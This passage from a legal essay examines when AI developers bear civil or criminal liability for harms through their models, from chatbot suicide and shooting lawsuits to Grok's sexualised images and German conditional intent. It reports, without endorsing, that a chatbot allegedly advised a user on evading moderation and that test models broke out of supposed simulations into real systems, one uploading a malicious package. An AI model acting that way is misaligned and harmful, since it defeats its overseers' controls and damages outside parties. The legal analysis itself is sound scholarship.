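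The reply is less convincing if the company chose that kind of answer in advance. Suppose engineers find in testing that the model refuses to explain how to disable alarms, and they retrain it to answer because locksmiths have complained. They chose deliberately, but for a lawful purpose. The same change would be evidence of intent if the company's records showed that nearly everyone asking was a burglar and that managers wanted to keep those subscribers. Jackson stressed in *Taamneh* that different allegations and a fuller record could lead to a different conclusion, so a court need not treat every kind of software as passive.

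### A general model, a fraud kit and a known burglar

The first hypothetical company sells access to a general model with ordinary safeguards. It knows from its own tests that the model sometimes writes convincing scam messages, and its staff are certain that some customers are swindlers. The company has not aided and abetted their frauds, because it offers everyone the same service and has done no more for the swindlers than the gun manufacturers did for the traffickers. A better filter might have stopped some of the frauds, but failing to build one is an omission. The victims would have a stronger case if a statute required such a filter, although Thomas doubted that breaching a duty to act would by itself make distant inaction substantial assistance.

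A second company fine-tunes a published model on thousands of successful scam emails. It advertises the result on a criminal forum, offers discounts to customers who send the most messages, and advises them on getting past spam filters. All three of Just Security's factors count against it, and its discounts and advice resemble the pharmacy's methods in *Direct Sales*. A website notice that the product is "for security training only" would not help the company much against that evidence.

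Prosecutors would still have to prove that a customer committed a crime with the company's help. If they could not, they might charge conspiracy, since an agreement to commit fraud can be a crime even if the fraud never happens. A victim suing for damages would try to trace the email that deceived them to this product. If that failed, the victim could argue that the company was as deeply involved in its customers' frauds as Hamilton was in Welch's burglaries. The developer of the original model would normally not be liable, because it had no part in the fine-tuning or the sales.

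The third company operates a general chatbot. Its monitoring software flags an account, and an employee reads the conversation. The user says he will burgle a particular warehouse on Friday and asks for help with the plan. The employee believes him but leaves the account open, and over the next two days the chatbot works out when the guards change shifts and how to disable the alarm.

This is the hardest case. *Taamneh* favours the company, because Thomas found no duty to cut off customers who use a service for crime. But the companies in *Taamneh* had no known connection with the attack, while the company here knows the account, the target and the date. The common-law rule that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wanted to preserve when the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cox* could apply. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court may treat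 the giver as intending to help, even if they did not want anyone to be shot. However, hers was a minority opinion, and *Rosemond* left a closely related question open for criminal cases.

The company's liability would depend on the facts. If the chatbot had only corrected the spelling in the burglar's job applications, the company would have given no real help with the crime. The employee may also have thought the burglar was writing a crime novel or boasting, and suspecting that a user might commit a burglary falls short of being practically certain of it. The case against the company would be much stronger if its software had automatically suspended the account and a manager had restored it because the user paid for the most expensive plan. The manager would then have taken a positive step to help one customer while knowing what that customer planned. A jury could reasonably infer intent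 from that, especially in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower.

Some state laws require less. In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation if they believe it "probable" that they are helping someone who intends to commit a crime, provide the means or opportunity for it, and in fact help that person commit a felony. A prosecutor there would not have to show that the employee or the manager wanted the burglary to succeed.

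## Recklessness and negligence when a model's use leads to injury

A victim who cannot prove that an AI company wanted a crime to succeed may still sue the company for its own carelessness in releasing a model, or continuing to run it, despite a risk that someone would get hurt. To win ordinary compensation, the victim need only show that a careful company would have foreseen the danger. Punitive damages and criminal liability generally require that somebody in charge noticed the danger and went ahead anyway.

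### Foreseeability and another person's crime

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and so caused an injury. That general kind of harm must have been foreseeable, but the exact accident need not have been.

In many of the chatbot cases, however, someone other than the developer directly caused the injury. Courts once tended to hold that a third party's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. Most now hold that it does not if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot avoid liability for a theft just because the stranger committed it. Suicide raises a similar problem, because older decisions often treated it as an independent act for which nobody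 else was responsible.

Liability can depend on the defendant's part in creating the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station with a large teenage audience offered a prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, whose contest had given listeners a reason to speed even though the station had not told them to.

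In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using Apple's video-call app crashed into a family's car and killed their five-year-old daughter. Apple knew of the danger, because it had applied for a patent on technology that would lock drivers' phones. An appeals court still held that Apple owed the family no duty. It reasoned that the driver's choice was a much closer cause of the crash, and it was unwilling to hold phone makers responsible for everyone who misuses a useful device. Plaintiffs in chatbot cases try to show that the software encouraged or advised the user, as a radio contest encouraged teenagers to speed in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), while developers prefer to compare their software to the phone in *Modisette*.

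It is harder to argue that a company should have warned someone, because American law imposes no general duty to protect strangers from a third person. The main exception is for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman the therapist could readily identify, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim.

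### Defects, warnings and punitive damages

A plaintiff who claims that the model is a defective product may not have to prove carelessness. A design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends in principle on what the maker knew, but that knowledge often matters in practice because many courts consider only foreseeable risks and ask whether a safer design was available.

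In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff must normally show that the maker knew of the danger or could have discovered it when it supplied the product. Such a claim suits the parents of a vulnerable teenager, who might have acted on a warning, but is of little use to the victims of a shooting, because a warning to users would have reached only the gunman.

Punitive damages go beyond compensation and depend much more on what people at the company actually thought. In California, a plaintiff can obtain them by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. For a corporate defendant, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in, authorised or approved that conduct. Unread alerts from a safety filter would therefore not be enough, nor would a junior engineer's worries that never reached a manager.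 Florida also requires clear and convincing evidence, and its definition of gross negligence for this purpose refers to "conscious disregard or indifference".

### The Pinto, the self-driving car and the dogs

In 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana road. The car's fuel tank caught fire and three teenage girls died. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew of the flaw in the tank and consciously disregarded it to save money. A jury acquitted the company in 1980.

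The acquittal is weaker evidence of a high bar for conviction than Just Security suggests. Because Indiana had only recently changed its law, the jury had to decide whether Ford was reckless in failing to warn owners or repair the car during the 41 days before the crash, and Ford had already announced a recall. In a California civil case about another Pinto fire, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. The evidence included Ford's own crash tests and cheap fixes it had decided not to make.

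In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a video stream. Federal accident investigators later reported that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The gap was foreseeable and serious, but a prosecutor would have had to show that people at Uber were aware of the risk and disregarded it.

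Marjorie Knoller, the defendant in *People v. Knoller* (2007), had ample warning that her dogs were dangerous. She and her husband kept two very large dogs in a San Francisco apartment building. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and needed muzzles and training, and in about 30 incidents the dogs had escaped control or threatened people and other dogs. Knoller admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. She continued to take them through the building without muzzles, and in 2001 they killed a neighbour.

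After Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbor, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The trial judge granted a new trial on that charge because he thought murder required her to know that her conduct had a high probability of causing death. An intermediate court held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court took a position between the two, requiring that the defendant be aware of endangering another person's life. A judge later reinstated the murder conviction.

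Knoller knew in detail how dangerous the two dogs were and that she could not control them, though she did not know whom they would kill or when. The case therefore gives some support to a prosecutor who can prove that a developer knew of a particular, repeated and deadly fault in its own model, even if the developer had never heard of the eventual victim. It is much less help against a developer that knew only that some people are violent and that some of them use chatbots.

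### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The company runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, and Sewell had become deeply attached to one of them. Garcia alleged that the company knew lifelike companions were dangerous for children. She did not need to allege that it knew about Sewell himself. She also alleged that its founders had worked at Google, where staff had raised safety concerns about similar technology.

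In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that releasing the app could create a foreseeable risk, which is enough to establish a duty of care under Florida law. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. These were pleading-stage rulings, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what the company had known.

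Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son's suicide that April. *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* lists wrongful death, design defect and failure to warn among their claims. They allege that ChatGPT discussed his suicide plans with him over months, and that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but no one intervened. They later alleged that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction not to end them.

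The alleged instruction matters more for punitive damages than the flags, which employees may never have read. Someone must have written and approved a new instruction, and that person can explain what they expected it to do. OpenAI might have had a humane reason for the change, since refusing to talk to someone in despair can also harm them.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam had misused the product and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told ChatGPT of recurring suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it. The causation argument is serious, and a jury would have to weigh it against the full conversations. The referrals help OpenAI less on foreseeability, because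 a company programs its model to recommend help only if it expects people in danger to use it.

### The account that OpenAI had banned

Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that a victim's lawsuit alleges OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened a second one, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

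Seven families sued OpenAI in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued in September. They allege negligence and aiding and abetting. According to Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI is accused of knowing about the planned attack and making a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators had judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended calling the Canadian police. The September complaints also allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators to protect the company's image, and that Altman ratified the decision.

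OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved, and denied that public relations had played any part. Both sides agree that the company banned the account and did not report it, for which Altman has publicly apologised. They disagree about what the employees who reviewed the conversations believed and who made the decision.

If the plaintiffs are right about the investigators, OpenAI knew far more than the defendants in *Garcia* or *Raine* allegedly did, because it knew eight months in advance that a specific person posed a threat of a specific kind of violence. Because the plaintiffs say the decision reached the chief executive, they may also satisfy California's rule on punitive damages against corporations. But it is harder for them than for Adam Raine's parents to show that OpenAI owed them a duty, at least a duty to call the police.

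In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI denies having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. An unredacted version of the motion became public on 7 December 2026, several weeks after it was filed, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI has a good argument under existing law, because ChatGPT's users are not OpenAI's patients and it is not clear that Van Rootselaar named anyone she meant to kill. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI chose to employ people to assess threats, and that a company that takes on this task must do it with care. That reply usually succeeds only if the company's efforts increased the danger or led others to rely on them.

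A California woman's lawsuit is closer to *Tarasoff* because the alleged victim was easier to identify. She says OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her claim that the company knew he was dangerous but failed to warn the people named in his chats or suspend his access.

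The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs blame ChatGPT's answers as well as the failure to warn. *Mother Jones* has reported that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on how to avoid OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The plaintiffs also claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90 per cent less.

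These figures support OpenAI's case that its safeguards mostly worked and that ChatGPT's answers did not cause the attack. They could also hurt the company, because a jury might wonder why 1,800 refusals to the same person did not lead anyone to look at the account.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is hearing the federal cases in San Francisco, has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. On 3 December she refused OpenAI's request to keep the conversations quoted in the complaints sealed, allowing only narrow redactions. OpenAI has separately argued that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province disagrees and filed its own suit against the company in San Francisco in October. The choice of court could affect the value of the claims, because Canadian courts award punitive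 damages less readily than American ones.

### Florida's investigation and lawsuit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University. Phoenix Ikner, a student there, faces murder charges. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He said Ikner had asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and when campus would be busiest, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026). OpenAI said the chatbot was "not responsible" for the crime.

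Uthmeier relies on a Florida law that treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as a principal, as guilty as the person who commits it. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* quotes him as saying that if the bot were a person, it would face a charge of first-degree murder. The comparison leaves out intent, which is the hardest element to prove. Florida juries in such cases must find that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen, and no one has suggested that anybody at OpenAI wanted a shooting.

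In *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, Ramsden and Loring (2026) think that a developer could also be liable if it knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. That describes recklessness, which better fits a different Florida crime: manslaughter by culpable negligence, meaning reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would then have to overcome the objection that the gunman's own decision caused the deaths. The state's subpoena looks suited to a recklessness case because it covers OpenAI's policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police. The investigation was still open in September.

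Uthmeier also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) covers suicides, addiction, bad medical advice and children's privacy as well as shootings, and its ten counts require different mental states.

| Claim | What Florida must prove about OpenAI's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices (four counts) | Generally nothing for liability; for fines of up to $10,000 a violation, that it knew or should have known |
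| Negligence | That a careful company would have foreseen the harm |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of the consequences |
| Design defect | Nothing, in principle |
| Failure to warn | That it knew of the danger or could have discovered it |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | That it knew its statement was false |
| Public nuisance | Unsettled for a product like this; Florida alleges that it knew or should have known |

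Florida's consumer law, which imposes fines for willful violations, treats a company's conduct as "willful" even if the company only should have known that it was unfair or deceptive.

In alleging gross negligence, Florida says OpenAI was aware "or should have been aware" of the danger, which is the language of ordinary negligence. Its more useful allegations are that OpenAI ignored its own scientists and that Altman personally pushed through the release of GPT-4o without enough safety review. Internal records confirming this would show a specific choice by a senior person, but the scientists' warnings would have to concern something like helping violent users. Florida also cites OpenAI's view that AI could lead to human extinction, which proves little about whether the company foresaw a campus shooting.

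The rulings in the civil case have so far concerned procedure. In September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

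An injunction prevents future harm, so Florida would not need to prove what Altman had in mind when he launched GPT-4o. It would need to show that it will probably win the case and that waiting for a trial would cause irreparable harm. A ban on offering ChatGPT to minors is obviously connected to the injuries in the complaint. A ban on developing new models is much less closely connected to them, since a new model might be safer than the one people already use.

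Victims of the shooting have brought their own federal lawsuits. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In a suit by one victim's widow, the company has also invoked the First Amendment. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports her reply that the amendment does not protect the company. In *Garcia*, Conway was not prepared to hold so early in the case that a chatbot's output is speech.

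### A few among hundreds of millions

The claims against OpenAI share the argument that a company serving hundreds of millions of people can be practically certain that a few of them will kill themselves or somebody else, and that some of those will discuss it with the chatbot first. Under this argument, a company that runs the service anyway has consciously disregarded a risk to human life.

OpenAI could not plausibly deny knowing about the risk. It estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With roughly 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. But this knowledge alone does not establish recklessness, because every large carmaker also knows that people will die in its cars this year. The risk must be unjustifiable as well as substantial. When a product has this many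 users, the total risk is nearly always substantial, so the case depends on whether the company was justified in taking it.

The social benefit of ChatGPT as a whole is a good answer to a plaintiff who says that OpenAI should never have released it. It is a much weaker answer to a narrower complaint, such as that OpenAI released a new model without the three extra weeks of testing that staff had requested. The relevant benefit is then that of having the new model three weeks earlier, which may be slight.

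A larger user base also makes it harder to justify omitting a safeguard. Suppose that one user in ten million plans a killing each year, and that a safety team costing $20 million could stop half of them. On average, the team would prevent one killing every 20 years at a service with a million users and, for the same cost, 25 a year at a service with 500 million. In practice, costs would rise with the number of users, but seldom in proportion.

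But some safeguards work badly at that size. Suppose that software detects 45 of the 50 people planning a killing on the larger service and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users. It would flag about 50,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 would be dangerous. A company that sent every flag to the police would expose many harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers, to visits from armed officers. Declining to do so is not conscious disregard. That changes once trained staff have read a conversation and concluded that the threat is credible, so the disputed facts in the Tumbler Ridge cases matter a great deal.

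Repeated warnings can remove a justification that was reasonable at first. Ramsden and Loring cite a recent civil verdict in New Mexico against Meta, where the evidence was that the company knew of specific, continuing harms to children on its platforms, received repeated warnings about particular failures, and kept the design choices that caused them while misrepresenting the platforms' safety to the public. A developer's own measurements can have the same effect. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave the desired response in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77 per cent for the previous version. Releasing the update was evidence of care. If a company had measured that difference and kept the worse version because users found it more engaging, a jury could reasonably call that conscious disregard.

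Knowing that a few users will do harm is therefore not enough by itself. A plaintiff seeking punitive damages must show that someone in authority knew about a particular weakness or person and rejected a workable precaution for a poor reason. The allegation about the changed instruction in *Raine* fits this description. So does the alleged decision to overrule the investigators in the Tumbler Ridge cases, if the courts accept that OpenAI had a duty to act. The claims over the Florida State University shooting look weaker unless internal records connect the warnings about GPT-4o to the kind of answers Ikner received.

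### Models that entered real systems during tests

In the summer of 2026 several developers learned that their tests had harmed outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. The company was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar incidents at Meta and Google.

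No criminal user was involved in the injuries these developers' models caused to the companies. Even so, the main federal computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits these cases poorly. Its principal offences apply to someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization", and the model is not a person who can commit them. The engineers who started a test intended it to attack simulated machines, or machines they had permission to use. If they honestly believed the test was isolated, they did not intend to enter anyone else's machines. Whoever misconfigured the connection may have been careless, but these offences require intent.

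In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a program that spread across the early internet and crashed far more computers than he had expected. The law required him to intend the access, not the damage, and he had designed the program to enter other people's computers. The AI developers' case differs because, by their own account, they had not meant their models to leave the test.

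An employee who noticed that a model had reached a real company's system and let the test continue would be much closer to Morris, because from then on the employee would know what the software was doing. A manager who suspected that the model had reached such a system and told staff not to check the network records might be willfully blind.

Anthropic concluded that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. This conclusion describes software and does not mean that anyone at Anthropic was legally reckless. However, it gives the company a written record of how its models may behave if a test is badly isolated.

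A developer that had never seen such an incident could argue that it reasonably trusted its test environment, though a plaintiff would answer that any careful company checks whether a hacking test can reach the internet. After the first incident, the developer knows that the isolation can fail and that its model may attack whatever it finds. If it runs the next test without checking the connection, it consciously takes a risk that has already led to a break-in. It therefore matters when staff learned of each break-in. If a company discovers four incidents at once, they do not show that it ignored three warnings. Rivals that read the public reports also have less excuse for making the same mistake.

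Even a reckless second test would be hard to prosecute under the Act. One of its offences covers recklessly causing damage, but only by someone who intentionally gained access, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the developer was practically certain the model would escape. The Act also lets some victims sue, but it expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. A company whose systems a model had entered would probably have to rely on state negligence law, under which many courts refuse compensation for purely financial losses.

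## Sexual images that users make with a model

At the end of December 2025, people on the social media platform X began replying to photographs of strangers with requests to undress them. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI had integrated into X, altered the photographs, including some of children, and posted the results publicly.

Victims, American states and foreign authorities are pursuing xAI or X over those few weeks, under rules that range from requiring knowledge to requiring no mental state. None of these cases is German, but German criminal law contrasts most sharply with American law, because a manager can be guilty of helping with a crime that they did not want anyone to commit.

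### What Grok produced and who complained

xAI gave all Grok users image generation and editing in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by Virginia that Rankin (2026) describes in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. A user needed only a photograph and a few words. On 2 January a woman in South Carolina posted a picture of herself fully clothed, and the next day she found a version on X that showed her in a revealing bikini, as Hendrix (2026) recounts.

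The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents some of the victims. CyberScoop reports that *The New York Times* counted 4.4 million Grok images over nine days, at least 1.8 million of them sexualised pictures of women. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material (CSAM). That goes further than the estimate, because some countries' legal definitions of CSAM may not cover a sexualised picture of a child in a swimsuit. But even if only one in a hundred met the definition, Grok would have made about 20 illegal images a day.

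Complaints reached the companies quickly. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, says she asked publicly and privately for the removal of sexual images of her, some of which Grok had made from childhood photographs. xAI failed to remove them, according to her lawsuit (Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). The British communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to demand action (Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*). Musk first responded by laughing at the images, and he praised the growth in X's users (Harrison Dupré, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, 2026).

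xAI changed the feature in stages. It first limited image requests on X to paying subscribers, which one group of plaintiffs says did not stop the deepfakes but "monetized" them (*Grok Lawsuit Alleges xAI has Intentionally Capitalized on Sexually Explicit, Non-Consensual AI*). By the middle of January X had said that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, as The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) recalls.

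The dates matter because xAI runs Grok itself and kept the feature running as the complaints arrived.

### The American cases

The woman from South Carolina leads a proposed class action alleging that Grok is a defective product. That claim need not depend on what xAI knew. xAI has asked the federal court in San José to halt the case while the company seeks to move it to Texas, according to KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. In July, a judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of another woman's suit to Texas (Mealey's, *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images*, 2026). In these disputes over location, the courts have not examined the evidence of xAI's mental state.

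The most serious allegations about intent come from a class action that Lieff Cabraser filed in March on behalf of minors. The plaintiffs allege that xAI deliberately designed Grok to create sexual content and advertised a "Spicy Mode" to attract users. They also allege that Grok's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) told it to assume "good intent" when users mentioned "teenage" or "girl".

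Federal law lets victims of child abuse image offences sue for damages, and its definition of these images includes photographs altered to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. But a plaintiff who relies on those offences must prove that the defendant acted knowingly. The alleged instruction would be useful evidence, like the one in *Raine*, but it might have had an innocent purpose, such as preventing Grok from refusing to draw a school play. It also does not show that anyone at xAI knew about a particular illegal image.

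Virginia and Oregon avoided much of this difficulty when they sued under their consumer protection laws on 23 November. Oregon accuses the companies of misrepresenting Grok's safety features, failing to disclose known risks and acting unconscionably (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). The claim about known risks requires knowledge. For fines, Oregon's statute counts a violation as willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unlawful. Both attorneys general allege much more than that, with Virginia alleging that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

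xAI has since become part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, under a new name. It blames the users, who it says deliberately broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also says that it tightened its protections promptly. In July it sued one of its own users in Texas, a 67-year-old man whom it accuses of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026)).

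This answer is strongest against a claim that xAI wanted these images made. It fits poorly with reports that simple requests were enough to produce them, although the company may be distinguishing pictures of people in bikinis from explicit images, which it says Grok should refuse. The answer is also weak against a consumer claim, because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have misleads its honest customers too. xAI is separately challenging a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, and Gizmodo reports that in September a judge declined to suspend the law while that case continues.

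### Britain, the European Union and France

On 12 January Ofcom opened an investigation into X's provider under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it swiftly once they are aware of it. Only the duty to remove content depends on knowledge. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, without proving that anyone there wanted illegal images.

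In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed an unrelated fault in its age checks (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had not found a breach by then. The case concerns X as a place where people share images, because the Act only partly covers chatbots. The Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, is also investigating (CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*). A breach of that law does not require intent, though intent or negligence can affect the fine.

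Jess Asato, a Labour MP, is suing xAI for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information, and is seeking a court order to prevent further images of her (JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026)). An English court held in 2021 that misuse of private information can be unintentional but must involve a positive act. xAI could therefore argue that the user committed the act, much as OpenAI argued about song lyrics in Munich.

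The European Commission's investigation of X was still pending in early December. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the systemic risks of their services, and the Commission can fine them for intentional or negligent breaches. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is part of X's service or a related system and so belonged in the reports. If she is right, the omission is good evidence of negligence. X might reply that it honestly thought Grok was a separate service. That would rebut a claim that the breach was intentional, but not necessarily a claim that it was negligent.

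Only the French case is criminal. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February (Indonesia Tribune, *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk*, 2026), and Musk did not appear for questioning in April. In May, the Paris prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). In late August, the prosecutor in charge of cybercrime was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026). X has called the investigation politically motivated.

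The suspected offences in the case, which also covers X's algorithms and Holocaust denial, include complicity in distributing child abuse images. Under the French penal code, an accomplice is someone who "knowingly" helps someone else commit a crime. In a 2021 ruling on the cement company Lafarge's payments to armed groups in Syria, France's highest court held that an accomplice need not share the criminal's aim. French prosecutors therefore need to prove knowledge, which is a lower standard than purpose but a higher one than awareness of a risk.

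### Conditional intent in German law

Germany has no general offence of carelessly helping someone else's crime. A helper must act intentionally, though conditional intent is enough. Courts find conditional intent when a person recognises a result as possible and not entirely remote, and approves of it or at least resigns themselves to it for the sake of another goal. A person who seriously trusts, rather than vaguely hopes, that the result will not happen is only negligent.

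In a 1955 case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance and first thought of choking him with a leather strap. They feared this might kill him, so they hit him with a sandbag instead. When the sandbag burst, they used the strap after all, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld their murder convictions even though they would have preferred him to live, because they had clearly seen the danger and accepted it in order to rob him.

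Under the Model Penal Code they would have been at least reckless. Recklessness also covers a person who sees a serious risk but honestly trusts that nothing will happen. German law treats that person as negligent, so conditional intent is narrower than recklessness. But conditional intent leads to liability for more serious crimes, including aiding another person's offence.

### The provider's help to the user

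*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) applies these rules to image generators. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars separately analysed the same hypothetical cases and then resolved their differences. In their starting case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and deliberately makes realistic CSAM with it.

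A user who makes a sexual image of a child with a model commits the main offence under section 184b of the German Criminal Code, even if nobody else sees it. If the image is a drawing or cartoon, making it is an offence only if the user intends to spread it. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the user, because supplying the model made the offence possible. German courts can convict only people, though they can fine a company for a manager's offence. Any employee who personally and intentionally helps a crime can be an accomplice, so Mojica-Hanke and colleagues oversimplify when they hold the company's legal representative responsible and not its developers.

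Under German law, the helper must at least accept both their own contribution and the user's offence. They must recognise the essential character of that offence, but they do not need to know who will commit it or when. General knowledge of misuse can therefore satisfy the foresight part of the test, though it is seldom enough in American law. Most of the dispute would be about acceptance, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider several kinds of evidence of it.

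Safeguards are the most important factor in whether a provider aided a user's offence. If the provider uses state-of-the-art moderation and reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, it is unlikely to have aided the offence. Missing or outdated safeguards may show that the provider consciously accepted the risk. The safeguards must be up to date when the user gets access to the model, which for a hosted service means at every request.

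The provider's technical expertise also counts, because an expert cannot easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse an image generator. If EU law requires the provider to assess risks, that assessment should also reveal the risk of misuse.

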